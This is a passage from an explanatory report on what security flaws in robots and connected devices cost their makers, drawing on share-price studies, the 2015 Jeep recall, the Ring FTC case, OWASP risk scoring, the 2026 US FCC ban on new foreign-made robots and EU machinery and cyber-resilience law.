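A customer's mistake can also damage the maker's reputation. Suppose a factory exposes a robot arm to the internet against the maker's advice, and an intruder uses it to injure a worker. News reports would probably name the robot's brand, and other buyers might avoid it without learning whose mistake it was. Ecovacs may have had a similar problem with its robot vacuums. The company said customers had reused stolen passwords, but the headlines were still about hackers taking over Ecovacs vacuums.

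Recorded Future rates the risk of brand damage from insecure robots as medium and the risk of disrupted operations as high. These ratings are the firm's judgements rather than measurements, and the firm sells information about security threats. Studies of share prices provide better evidence, although most of them are about stolen data.

### How an event study works

An event study estimates how investors reacted to a piece of news. Researchers first measure how a company's shares normally move with the market. They then calculate:

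abnormal return = actual return − return predicted from the market

Suppose a robot maker's shares usually move 1.2 times as much as the market. On the day a newspaper reports a serious flaw, the market falls by 1% and the maker's shares fall by 3%. The predicted return is −1.2%, so the abnormal return is −1.8%. If the company was worth $2 billion, investors' reaction removed about $36 million from its value.

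Researchers usually add up the abnormal returns over several days, since news can leak early or spread slowly. They also average the results across many companies so that unrelated good and bad news tends to cancel out.

The result reflects more than reputation because investors react to all the costs they expect from the attack, including repairs, fines and lost production. Their estimates may also be wrong.

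### What happened to the shares of attacked companies

Kamiya, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks*, collected 307 attacks on 224 US companies between 2005 and 2017. In every case an outsider had broken in electronically and personal information was lost. The researchers measured the share-price reaction to 165 of the attacks:

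| Attacks | Number | Average abnormal return over 3 days | Over 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 165 | −0.84% | −1.10% |
| Financial information lost, such as card numbers | 118 | −1.09% | −1.46% |
| Other personal information lost | 47 | −0.23% | −0.20% |

The losses in the last row are too small to distinguish from chance. The simple three-day comparison between the two kinds of attack is also inconclusive. But after allowing for differences between the companies, the researchers found that losing financial information made the fall about 1.8 percentage points larger.

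Customers and rating agencies also seem to have lost trust in the attacked companies. Sales growth at companies that lost financial information was about 3.2 percentage points lower after the attack than at similar companies, mainly among large companies and retailers. Their credit ratings fell by about a third of a notch. Both results are only weakly significant. Competitors' shares also fell, by an average of 0.37% over three days, so an attack on a careless robot maker might lower the share price of a careful one.

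Kamiya and colleagues also tried to separate direct costs from the rest of the loss. Across 75 attacks after which the victims' market value fell by a total of $104 billion, they found that direct costs explained only about 1% of the fall. That figure greatly overstates the case for reputational harm, because the researchers included only attacks after which the shares fell. If five companies' shares rise by 2% and five fall by 2%, the average change is zero, but counting only the five that fell produces a 2% loss. The researchers also had cost figures for only 21 of the 75 attacks and counted the others as zero. A few huge companies also dominate the total. The average loss was about $1.4 billion, but the median was $259 million.

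Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues, in *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, question whether there is a general effect. They studied 167 incidents at 73 North American companies between 2012 and 2022. The average three-day loss was 0.74%, almost the same as the 0.77% that Kamiya and colleagues found with a comparable method. The two groups disagree about whether a loss of this size could be due to chance.

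Researchers judge this with a t-statistic, which divides the average by its estimated uncertainty. A value above about 2 or below about −2 usually counts as significant. Maréchal and colleagues got −1.86 with the ordinary calculation and −0.70 after two corrections. One correction allows for share prices swinging more than usual around an attack. The other allows for similar companies' shares moving together, so the 167 incidents provide less independent evidence than 167 unrelated ones would.

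Data breaches still stood out in their results, with an average loss of 1.3%, and so did health companies, with an average loss of 5.2%. *The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News* (Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali, 2025) similarly found stronger reactions where society expects more privacy from a company. This could matter to the maker of a toy that records children.

A typical loss of around 1%, or about $20 million for the $2 billion robot maker, is therefore plausible but uncertain. Losses also differ widely between companies, and a result that could be due to chance does not prove that the true effect is zero.

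### Whether the losses last

Clare and Coggeshall looked at a longer period, comparing companies that reported 176 incidents, each affecting at least 10,000 people, with the Russell 3000, an index covering most of the US stock market. These companies were 0.8% behind the index after 51 trading days and 4.9% behind after 251, roughly a year. By day 299 the gap had narrowed to 4.0%. Health companies narrowed their gap from 8.3% at its worst to 2.1% at the end, while banks and other financial companies were still about 8% behind.

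These figures are weaker evidence of lasting harm than they look. The study has no test of statistical significance, and a great deal can happen to a company in a year. Suppose individual shares typically end a year 40 percentage points above or below the index. Even if all 176 results were independent, the uncertainty in their average would be:

40 ÷ √176 ≈ 3.0 percentage points

A gap of 4.9 points is only about 1.6 times that, below the usual cut-off of 2. The price data also ends in 2024, so incidents from that year cannot contribute to the one-year result. Clare works for ISS-Corporate, which sells cyber-risk scores, and the study ends by recommending them.

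The insurance broker Aon found a much larger average loss of 27% of share value after cyber events that damaged a company's reputation (reported in Canadian Underwriter, 2025). That figure excludes attacks that did no reputational damage, so it cannot be used to predict the cost of an average attack.

Company accounts avoid some of the problems with share prices. In *How do cyber attacks impact corporate balance sheets and income statements?*, Mutallimov, Etgar Itzhaki and Moore (2026) compared companies' accounts for a year after 338 incidents with those of similar companies that had not been attacked. After data breaches, companies' liabilities rose by up to about 13% as they paid for repairs and new systems, but their operating income had no lasting fall. After ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's computers and demand payment, liabilities barely changed but operating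 income was significantly lower three and four quarters later.

Most of the lasting damage to earnings followed attacks that stopped companies from operating. Some customers may have left because they no longer trusted the company, and others because they needed a supplier that could deliver, but the accounts don't show which.

### Why machines that move may be different

A hijacked factory arm can stop production, so it is more like a ransomware attack than the theft of a customer database. Ransomware victims' accounts are probably a better guide to an operator's costs than the average fall in share prices after a data breach.

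A maker's losses could be larger than those in the data-breach studies. Someone whose card number leaks may never notice any harm, and the bank usually replaces the card, but a video of a robot hitting a child would be much harder to forget. It is also easier for owners to stop using a robot vacuum than to change banks. Regulators also have stronger powers over dangerous products, including recalls.

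The losses could also be smaller. A flaw that researchers demonstrate on their own robot has no victims, and buyers may not expect it to affect them. A factory that has built its production line around one maker's robot arms cannot easily replace them. The best-known recall over a hacked machine supports this view.

### The Jeep recall of 2015

In July 2015, two security researchers took remote control of a Jeep Cherokee while a Wired journalist drove it on a highway. Woodall and Menn (2015) report in *Fiat Chrysler U.S. to recall vehicles to prevent hacking* that the researchers sent commands to the engine, steering and brakes, and switched off the engine while the car was moving. The journalist had volunteered for the demonstration.

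Fiat Chrysler, which made the Jeep, first tried to reassure the public by stressing that nobody had unlawfully hacked its vehicles in the real world, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Fiat Chrysler recalls 1.4 million Dodge, Jeep, Ram vehicles over hacking concerns*. Within days, the company recalled 1.4 million vehicles. A spokesman for the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, called it the first vehicle recall over cybersecurity.

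The company still would not call the flaw a safety defect. NHTSA disagreed in its recall letter, *Radio Software Security Vulnerabilities* (2015), and told the company that it had to complete the recall regardless. NHTSA relied on a demonstration on one car and did not wait for a crash.

The repair had two parts. The mobile network that connected the cars closed the route that the researchers had used, which owners did not have to do anything about. Fiat Chrysler also posted owners a USB stick with corrected software, or they could visit a dealer. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017) shows how long the second part took:

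| Report filed | Vehicles dealt with | Share of the recall |
|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | 537,305 | 38% |
| January 2016 | 967,732 | 68% |
| July 2017 | 1,397,612 | 99% |

In September 2015 the company recalled another 7,810 vehicles over a similar concern, according to Fortune (2015).

Fiat Chrysler's US-traded shares fell by 2.5% on the day of the main recall. This is the actual return, not the abnormal return, so the wider market may have caused part of the fall. Becker Law's *Fiat Chrysler's Very Bad, Very Expensive Week* (2015) also describes further recalls, an order to buy back half a million defective pickup trucks and a record fine at around the same time. An event study of this one company could not separate investors' reaction to the hack from their reaction to this other news.

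Jeep's sales show no sign that buyers deserted the brand. FCA US (2015), the company's American division, reported that Jeep sales in August, the first full month after the demonstration, were 18% higher than a year earlier and the best in the brand's history. The Cherokee, the model used in the demonstration, also set a record. A year later, Cherokee sales had risen another 41%, according to Fox Business' *Gains for Jeep Help Keep Fiat Chrysler Automobiles' Sales Growth Going*.

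The exact percentages may be unreliable, because in 2019 the company paid $40 million to settle US Securities and Exchange Commission charges that it had inflated its monthly sales figures between 2012 and 2016. Sales might also have grown faster without the hack, since sport utility vehicles were popular at the time. Still, the company would have had difficulty reporting an 18% rise if demand had collapsed.

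Four buyers also sued Fiat Chrysler and Harman, the supplier that designed the vulnerable entertainment system, on behalf of everyone who had bought or leased an affected vehicle. Justia's *Flynn v. FCA US LLC* (2022) notes that nobody had successfully hacked any vehicle except the one in the demonstration. According to Bloomberg Law's *Fiat Chrysler Beats Drivers’ Appeal in Jeep-Hacking Class Action* (2022), the appeal court ruled that the owners could not sue because they had not shown that they overpaid. The companies won, but only after seven years of litigation. Most people remember the incident as the Jeep hack, which shows how a supplier's flaw can become its customer's problem.

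### Ring's camera takeovers

Ring, an Amazon subsidiary, makes home security cameras and video doorbells. SecurityWeek's *FTC Sending $5.6 Million in Refunds to Ring Customers Over Security Failures* reports that hackers watched customers' videos and in some cases took over the devices to threaten and harass people, including children and elderly customers.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, took action against Ring in May 2023. According to The Record, it accused the company of failing to stop attackers from trying leaked or guessed passwords, despite warnings from employees and security researchers. It also accused Ring of giving staff too much access to customers' videos. The FTC said one employee had viewed thousands of recordings of women in places like bedrooms and bathrooms. Ring could not determine how many others had done the same because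 it had not monitored access properly.

Only part of the Ring case concerns a compromise as defined here, because an employee who misuses the company's own access is not an outside attacker. The settlement covered both employee misuse and outside attacks, and does not show how much each contributed. Because Ring settled, no court tested the allegations.

Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million for refunds and to introduce a new privacy and security programme. The FTC later sent 117,044 payments totalling more than $5.6 million, or about $48 each. Ring's owner, Amazon, had sales of about $575 billion in 2023, so the settlement equalled roughly five minutes of its revenue. The money alone would hardly persuade Amazon to spend more on security. The new obligations and the public description of what had happened in customers' bedrooms may have mattered more.

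No public sales figures show how many buyers Ring lost. Distrust of its cameras resurfaced in 2026, when Amazon advertised them during the Super Bowl with a story about finding a lost dog. Lichtenberg (2026), in *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*, reports that many viewers saw a surveillance network instead, and that the backlash seemingly led Amazon to end a partnership with a police surveillance company. No hacker caused this reputational loss, which shows that people can lose trust in a camera even when it works as its maker intended.

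### The missing evidence on robot makers

No published study appears to measure the effect of a compromise on a robot maker's sales, share price or contracts. The lost contract in Recorded Future's scenario is fictional.

Security flaws do not appear to have stopped Unitree from growing. Recorded Future notes that in March 2026, about six months after researchers published UniPwn, Unitree filed for a stock-market listing that would reportedly raise $610 million. Unitree might still have sold more robots without the flaws, and its accounts would not show hospitals or police forces that decided against buying one.

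Share prices may never show clearly how much a compromise hurts some makers. Private companies have no public share price. SharkNinja has one, but it also sells blenders, air fryers and many other appliances, so its overall results could hide a fall in vacuum sales. A better test would compare a retailer's sales of the affected vacuum with its sales of similar models before and after the disclosure. Retailers have this information but seldom publish it.

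### Reputation in a risk score

A company has to decide how much to spend on security before it knows what a compromise would cost. Some risk assessment methods include reputation in that decision. NIST SP 800-30, a guide from the US standards agency, lists damage to an organisation's image or reputation among the possible harms, but ISO/SAE 21434, the road-vehicle standard behind the Gemini assessment, leaves reputation out.

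The Risk Rating Methodology from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, gives reputation its own score. It rates the impact on a business using four factors, each on a scale from 0 to 9. Suppose a company makes home robots, and a flaw would let strangers watch through several thousand of them. An assessor might choose:

| Factor | Assessor's judgement | Score |
|---|---|---|
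| Financial damage | Minor effect on annual profit | 3 |
| Reputation damage | Brand damage | 9 |
| Non-compliance | Minor violation | 2 |
| Privacy violation | Thousands of people | 7 |
| **Mean** | | **21/4 = 5.25** |

A mean below 3 is low, from 3 to below 6 is medium, and 6 or above is high, so the impact here is medium. If the assessor used the worst score instead, as in the Gemini assessment, the impact score would be 9, which is high. In OWASP's matrix, a very likely attack is a high risk if its impact is medium and a critical risk if its impact is high.

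Because the scores are averaged, the reputation score has almost no effect on the impact rating here. If the assessor expected minimal damage to the brand and scored reputation 1 instead of 9, the mean would fall to 13/4 = 3.25, which is still medium. But if reputation stayed at 9 and a lawyer judged the flaw a clear violation of the law, compliance would score 5 instead of 2. The mean would then be 6, and the impact would be high.

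OWASP lets assessors average the scores, but they can also identify the factors that matter most, give them extra weight or change the scores. This is useful for robot makers because some of the standard scores suit them badly. For example, losing major accounts scores 4 and losing goodwill scores 5, but a company that sells most of its robot arms to three carmakers would surely rather lose some goodwill than a major account.

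### Whether companies should score reputation

The main argument for scoring reputational damage is that companies spend money on risks that appear in their own assessments. OWASP gives the example of spending $100,000 to prevent $2,000 of fraud a year, which would take 50 years to pay for itself, but adds that damage to the company's reputation could cost much more than the fraud. A robot maker likewise has little direct financial reason to prevent harm if most of it falls on strangers who cannot easily make the company pay, but fear of bad publicity can give it one. SharkNinja's quick fix after its vacuum flaw became public suggests that this can work.

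An assessor may count the same loss twice, because sales lost through brand damage also belong under financial damage. In the home-robot example, the assessor expects serious harm to the brand but only a minor effect on profit. Both judgements can be right if the harm takes years to affect sales, but the assessor should explain why.

A more serious objection is that such a score can give more weight to the company's image than to the victim's safety. OWASP's standard factors do not include injury, although it suggests that a military application might add a factor for loss of life. If an intruder could start a factory arm beside a worker, an assessor might score financial damage 3, reputation 5, compliance 5 and privacy 3 (the lowest privacy score OWASP lists). The mean is 4, so an attack that could kill someone is rated as medium impact. Adding a fifth factor for safety, scored 9, raises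 the mean only to 5, which is still medium.

Scoring reputation can also reward concealment, because a company's image suffers only if people find out. A burglar who silently watches a family through a robot vacuum does them more harm than a prankster who makes it swear, but the prankster is more likely to appear in the news. A company could lower its risk score without repairing a flaw by keeping it secret, which would reduce both the expected damage to its reputation and one of OWASP's likelihood factors, how well attackers know about the flaw. Companies already have reasons to say little. Mutallimov and colleagues found that cyberattacks affected company accounts in ways that the companies did not reveal in their public statements.

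A robot maker could avoid the worst of these problems by rating harm to people separately and never letting a low business score reduce that rating. Reputational risk could then raise a repair's priority but not lower it. When scoring reputation, the assessor should also assume that both the flaw and the date the company first learned of it will become public, so that keeping quiet would no longer improve the score.

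## The US decision to block new foreign-made robots

On 28 July 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) stopped approving new models of foreign-made mobile robots for import and sale. The FCC authorises equipment that uses radio signals, and most electronic devices need its authorisation before anyone can import, market or sell them in the country. The decision affects every maker with a factory abroad, including those whose robots have no known flaws, whereas a recall or a fine usually concerns one company's product.

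The FCC keeps a Covered List of equipment and services that the government considers an unacceptable risk to national security or Americans' safety. Products on the list cannot receive a new authorisation. The early entries named companies, such as the Chinese telecoms maker Huawei. Since December 2025 the FCC has also listed whole categories of foreign-made products. It began with drones and home routers, and on 28 July it added robots and power inverters, which connect solar panels and batteries to the grid.

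The FCC did not assess the robots itself. The FCC (2026) explains in a fact sheet that it can update the list only at the direction of national security authorities. The White House convened a group of agencies, which sent the FCC a National Security Determination on 27 July. The FCC (2026) accepted the group's findings and definitions in its notice the next day.

### Which robots the rule covers

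The listing applies to "advanced robotic devices". Mondaq's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices To The Covered List* reproduces the definition, which has four conditions. The device must:

- be able to move around on the ground;
- work at a distance from a human operator, following commands or its own sensors;
- weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg), including any docking station;
- contain a sensor that perceives its surroundings, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second, and software that controls its movement, data collection or remote commands.

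Most robot vacuums meet all four criteria. K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) reports that the FCC has confirmed that vacuums and robot lawnmowers are covered if they fit the definition. Fixed factory arms are exempt, but robots that drive around a factory are not. Crowell & Moring's *FCC Clarifies Covered List for Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* notes that the FCC's August guidance also includes automated guided vehicles, which carry goods around warehouses and plants. The definition excludes road vehicles, trains, underwater vehicles, medical devices and drones, though drones have their own entry on the list.

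A robot counts as foreign-produced if it fails the test in the Buy American Act, a law on government purchasing. To pass, a company must manufacture the robot in the United States, and US-made components must account for more than 65% of the cost of all components, or 75% from 2029. If an Ohio company assembles a robot from $10,000 worth of components, including $7,000 worth made in the US, the robot would pass in 2028 but fail in 2029.

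Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) points out that components from allied countries do not count as domestic. The test also does not depend on where the robot's designers and programmers work. A robot assembled in Texas from mostly American parts would pass even if a company in China wrote its software and sent its updates.

### What companies can still sell and repair

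Shops can still import and sell models that the FCC authorised before 28 July, and owners can keep using them. The decision does not affect federal government purchases either. The FCC could revoke existing authorisations, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration bans new Chinese humanoid robots, to protect US AI build-out*, but the July notice did not revoke any.

The listing would have stopped makers from updating robots they had already sold, because FCC rules in force since December 2025 bar even minor changes to equipment on the list. The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) therefore suspended that ban for software updates that protect consumers, at least until 1 January 2029. Without the waiver, a maker that found a flaw like the one in the DJI vacuums could not legally have sent customers a software fix.

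The waiver does not cover changes to hardware, which could leave some flaws unfixed for longer. Unitree said that only its next generation of hardware could stop strangers from imitating the G1 humanoid's radio remote control. If the FCC treats that generation as a new model, Americans will be able to buy the vulnerable G1 but not its safer replacement, unless Unitree obtains an exemption.

### Conditional approval by the Department of War

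Only the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, can grant such an exemption. It can approve one robot or a whole class. Applicants must disclose their owners, factories and suppliers, and submit a plan for moving production to the United States. Sidley adds that the plan must give figures for hiring, factory space and investment, and that applications close on 1 January 2028.

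Steptoe's *FCC Announces Further Covered List Conditional Approvals* (2026) lists seven companies whose products the department had approved by 26 October. Four are American: Matic, which makes a robotic floor cleaner, and the robotics companies Volley, Vulcan and Haystack. The others are Husqvarna of Sweden, ANSCER of India and T-Robotics of South Korea. None is Chinese, but the list does not show whether any Chinese maker had applied.

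Steptoe's *FCC Conditional Approvals For Advanced Robots Show A Path Forward For Manufacturers* reports that the approvals for Husqvarna and ANSCER have no end date and last as long as each company keeps to its production plan and its products pass updated vetting. A company can therefore lose its approval by failing to build a factory, even if its robots are secure.

### How the determination assesses risk

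The determination warns that attackers could take control of robots remotely, that foreign intelligence services could use robots' sensors to watch Americans, and that the United States could come to depend on foreign suppliers for machines its industry needs. It also mentions insecure software updates (Cooley, 2026).

Dependence on suppliers differs from the other two risks because software repairs cannot reduce it. Even if a robot were perfectly secure, a foreign government could stop exports. Domestic factories can reduce this risk. US officials want to avoid a repeat of what happened with rare earth minerals, where China used its control of supply to win concessions.

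The determination relies on three cases, which K&L Gates summarises, as evidence of the danger of hacking. They closely match the access to thousands of DJI vacuums, the UniPwn flaw in Unitree's robots, and the remote-access service in Unitree's older Go1. K&L Gates calls them security incidents, but none was a confirmed attack on a victim, so they are weak evidence of how likely such attacks are.

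The findings that the FCC quotes include no estimate of likelihood and no score for any device. They give every foreign-made robot in the category the same rating, "unacceptable". A threat analysis like the one for Gemini would instead ask whether all the robots share a key, whether the maker's server checks who owns which machine, and how badly the robot could hurt someone. The place of production does not answer those questions, as a comparison of machines with and without known flaws shows:

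| Machine | Known security problem | Would a new model need conditional approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Unitree G1 humanoid | Takeover by Bluetooth | Yes |
| Husqvarna robot mowers | None among the determination's three cases | Yes, and Husqvarna has it |
| Ghost Robotics Vision 60 | An intruder could lock out the operator | Only if it fails the Buy American test |
| Universal Robots' fixed arms | A flaw with a CVSS score of 9.8 | No, because they do not move around |
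| Eiliko toy | Strangers could read conversations and change its answers | No, because it weighs too little |

The government can quickly apply a rule for a whole category, without access to a maker's software, and a company cannot get around it by preparing one unusually secure robot for a test. But such a rule gives a foreign maker little reason to fix flaws, unless the maker hopes for an exemption. It also leaves a large risk, because the decision did not make a G1 already in an American laboratory any harder to attack.

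### The case for judging robots by country

Supporters want the United States to act before it relies on foreign robots. The FCC collected favourable statements in *What They Are Saying* (2026). In one, Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, warns that robots could map facilities and be manipulated remotely.

The best reason to consider a robot's country of origin is that the country's government could order the maker to hand over recordings or send its robots a malicious update. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work. Unlike a hacker, the maker would not need to find a flaw, because it already controls the update channel and the cloud service.

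Testing cannot rule this out. Inspecting a robot's software today does not show what next year's update will contain, and outsiders cannot realistically examine every update for every model before the maker sends it. They also cannot see what happens on the maker's servers. The G1's unannounced reports to servers in China make the concern more concrete, although the sample Mayoral-Vilches published described only the machine's condition. As K&L Gates describes them, none of the determination's three cases involves a government ordering a maker to misuse its robots.

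### The charge of protectionism

China's foreign ministry accused Washington of using national security as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. Its spokesperson, Mao Ning, said protectionism would harm American businesses and consumers, according to Liu (2026), in *China's humanoid robots have been taking over the global market*. The ministry has an obvious interest in making this charge, but parts of the policy support it. For example, applicants are asked how many square feet of factory space they plan to build, which a security rule would not normally require.

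American companies also stand to gain. Semafor's *FCC ban on new Chinese robots poses challenges for US firms* reports that US robot makers had lobbied for months for action against cheap Chinese humanoids. Evan Beard, chief executive of the American company Standard Bots, welcomed the decision because it would keep "foreign-subsidized robots" from dominating the market. This trade argument is slightly odd coming from a maker of industrial arms, since the rule exempts foreign arms that are fixed in place. *Did the FCC Just Ban Foreign Robots*, by FAI, a think tank that supports the decision, calls it mainly a security measure but acknowledges that it also works as industrial policy.

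Critics can also point to serious flaws in products from two US companies, Ghost Robotics and SharkNinja, which show that an American company's robots are not necessarily secure. These flaws do not rebut the argument about government orders, because the danger that a maker will obey a hostile state is separate from the danger that a flaw will let in strangers. An American maker's products could have more flaws than Unitree's without the maker being subject to orders from Beijing. Buyers in other countries may have the same worry about orders from Washington.

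The argument about government orders supports a narrower rule than the one the FCC adopted, because it gives no reason to treat a Swedish robot lawnmower like a Chinese humanoid robot. Sidley compares the decision with the US Commerce Department's rule on internet-connected cars, which applies to links with China or Russia. Cleary Trade Watch's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Robotics, Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026) reports that a defence bill passed by the House of Representatives on 22 July would similarly stop the Pentagon from buying humanoids made by "foreign adversaries".

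A rule based on who controls the company and its software would stop Chinese companies from getting around it by moving final assembly to a third country, as supporters could say the worldwide rule does. It would also cover a Chinese-controlled robot built in the United States, which the FCC's rule misses if the robot contains enough American parts. The FCC's rule also lets Chinese makers keep updating the robots they have already sold, and a government could order them to misuse that update channel.

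The exemptions may narrow the rule in practice. The Straits Times cites sources who expected the FCC to exempt many suppliers from outside China, and the first seven approvals are consistent with that.

### Effects on Unitree and other makers

Unitree warned investors that its future models might not reach the American market, but said its main existing products could stay on sale. The US share of its revenue had already fallen to 13.3% before the decision, according to *China's Unitree Robotics flags risks to future US sales under FCC restrictions* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times. TrendForce's *US Restrictions on Humanoid Robot Imports Temporarily Curb Chinese Competition* (2026) puts the share at 13% to 20%. Losing the whole American market would hurt Unitree but probably not ruin it, and continued sales of its current models should make any loss gradual.

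In June the Pentagon added Unitree to a list of companies that it says have ties to the Chinese military or assist it, which Beijing disputes, according to CBS News' *Humanoid robot imports banned as U.S. targets Chinese products*. The FCC's entry names no company and would apply to Unitree's new models even if the Pentagon withdrew its claim.

American makers also face higher costs, because many use Chinese motors and batteries or assemble their robots abroad. *Washington's robot curbs could slash the U.S.'s humanoid robotics revenue by 58%* (Ganglani, 2026) mentions a report that some start-ups had carried parts home from China in their luggage. In late October the FCC gave the chipmaker Intel a one-year waiver to keep updating and maintaining some of its automated guided vehicles, after Intel said there was no domestic alternative.

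The 58% in Ganglani's headline comes from the market research firm IDC. Its analysts estimated that US revenue from humanoids in 2030 would be 58% lower than without the restrictions. Ganglani explains that makers replace humanoid models more often than vacuums, so they need new authorisations sooner. The article also seems to attribute to humanoids a loss of more than $6 billion and a fall in annual growth from 13% to 9%. In its own August analysis, IDC (2026) gives those figures for household cleaning, professional and humanoid robots combined, with total revenue 18% below its earlier forecast by 2030. A quick calculation supports IDC's version. Over five years, the slower growth would leave revenue at:

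1.09⁵ ÷ 1.13⁵ ≈ 0.84, or about 16% lower

That is close to 18%, given the rounding, and far from 58%. These figures come from a model that assumes the restrictions stay in place, so generous exemptions would reduce the losses. Still, IDC (2026) notes in a later post that a rule meant to help American humanoid makers could shrink their home market, and that humanoids have the largest loss of any category it tracks.

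The restrictions could also hinder security research. K&L Gates reports that the FCC has proposed letting a company import only 40 foreign-made robots for research and development without authorisation, down from 4,000. US researchers could still buy models already on sale, but they might find flaws in newer ones later than researchers in other countries.

### Flaws, nationality and trade

The decision is poor evidence of how much security flaws cost a robot maker. Flaws in DJI's and Unitree's products helped to justify it, but it now affects Husqvarna and other companies that had nothing to do with those flaws. American tariffs had also changed since 2025, and the Pentagon listing came only weeks before the FCC's decision, so if Unitree's American sales fall in 2027, nobody will be able to attribute the whole fall to lost trust.

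Comparisons could separate some of these causes. Comparing Unitree's sales before and after researchers published UniPwn, in countries without restrictions, would help show the effect of the flaws. Comparing how the Department of War treats a Chinese and a Korean maker with similar robots and production plans would show how much nationality matters. If the department rejected a secure robot only because its maker would not build an American factory, the reason would be trade policy.

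Little of this evidence existed by December 2026. Models already on sale delay the decision's effects, and IDC expects the combined US market in 2027 to be only about 4% smaller than it had earlier forecast.

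## Assessing a factory robot under European rules

European Union law makes the manufacturer assess the dangers of each machine before selling it, wherever the factory is, whereas how the US decision treats a new robot depends mainly on where its maker produces it. Two European laws matter most for a robot arm. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, aims to prevent injuries, including those that result from tampering. The *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers the security of most products that contain software and can connect to a device or network.

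Under the Regulation, a robot arm with no gripper and no specific task is usually "partly completed machinery". The integrator, the company that adds a gripper, a camera and a task, makes the finished machine. It is therefore the manufacturer and has to assess the machine, even if another company's name is on the arm. Integrators are often much smaller than the companies that make the arms.

### What the Machinery Regulation requires against tampering

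An annex to the Regulation lists the health and safety requirements that a machine must meet. One section, on "protection against corruption", deals with tampering:

- Connecting another device to the machine, directly or remotely, must not create a dangerous situation.
- The manufacturer must identify the software and data that safety depends on, and protect them against "accidental or intentional corruption".
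- The machine must be able to show which safety software it is running.
- The machine must collect evidence of any change to its software or settings, whether or not the change was legitimate.

Another section requires control systems to withstand, where appropriate, "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties leading to a hazardous situation". They must also log interventions and new versions of safety software, and keep each entry for five years. Such a log could have shortened the investigation at the Polish heat and power plant, where resetting the controllers erased their records, but only if the plant had stored a copy elsewhere. The log exists "exclusively to demonstrate the conformity" of the machine when an authority asks, so this requirement alone does not give an injured worker the right to see it.

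An older kind of safety rule also helps against intruders. If a machine has several control positions, using one must lock out the others, except for their stop buttons. A robot that let a second person steer it at the same time as the operator, as Ghost Robotics' Vision 60 did, would have trouble meeting this rule. Machines built specially for the military or police are exempt.

It is unclear how much malice a manufacturer has to foresee. The Regulation defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as the result of "readily predictable human behaviour" and mentions attackers separately, in the requirement for control systems. The law firm Gowling WLG writes in *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026) that such misuse will explicitly include malicious acts by third parties, but the Regulation does not support this. This matters because a manufacturer has to consider foreseeable misuse in the whole design,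 including the guards and the instructions.

The Regulation also counts only injury and damage to health as risks. An intruder who makes a robot arm produce weak welds, or watches the factory through the arm's camera, may not create a risk under this definition.

### What the Cyber Resilience Act adds

The Cyber Resilience Act covers some of these other harms because it protects the product's data and functions as well as people's physical safety. A manufacturer must assess the product's security risks, sell it without known exploitable flaws, and fix flaws found later. This support must normally last at least five years, and longer for products that people are likely to keep using beyond that, such as robot arms.

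Products should install security updates automatically where suitable. The Act's preamble says this may not be suitable in industry. That is sensible, because a robot arm that changed its software during a shift might then move in ways that a person working beside it did not expect.

The Act also sets deadlines for reporting attacks. Article 14, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 14 Reporting obligations of manufacturers* (2024), requires a manufacturer to report "any actively exploited vulnerability contained in the product with digital elements". The report goes to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. DataGuidance gives the deadlines as 24 hours for an early warning, 72 hours for a fuller notification, and 14 days after a fix becomes available for a final report. Severe security incidents have the same first two deadlines, with a final report due a month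 later.

The duty to report a vulnerability applies only if it is "actively exploited", meaning there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission. A demonstration alone does not meet this test. Universal Robots would not have had to report its critical flaw on the evidence available in May 2026, and SharkNinja would not have had to report tokay0's research. Both could have reported them voluntarily.

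The reporting duty in Article 14 of the Cyber Resilience Act applies to manufacturers, although NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) says that "all entities" must now report. A factory that discovers an intruder in its robots may have duties under other laws, but the robots' manufacturer cannot report the attack unless someone tells it.

### The timetable and its amendments

| Date | What applies |
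|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Reporting under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| 11 December 2027 | Most other duties under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 2 August 2028 at the latest | New AI requirements within the Machinery Regulation |

The first deadline has passed. Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act 24-Hour Reporting Duties Start September 11, 2026* (2026) explains that manufacturers must now report exploited flaws, even in products they sold before the Act's other duties begin. The Machinery Regulation is less demanding about older machines because it lets shops and distributors keep selling products that reached the market under the previous rules before 20 January 2027. A robot arm sold in December 2026 could therefore work for many years without the new protections.

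The AI requirements are the main change. In July 2026 the European Union adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that simplifies its AI rules. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by the French occupational risk organisation EUROGIP, explains that a camera system that detects people could previously have fallen under both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. Perlo and colleagues criticised this overlap as confusing in 2025. The European Commission must now write the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems into the Machinery Regulation, and these requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

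The new law did not change the January 2027 date. For up to 18 months, AI that protects workers will have to meet the Regulation's general safety requirements but not the detailed ones for AI.

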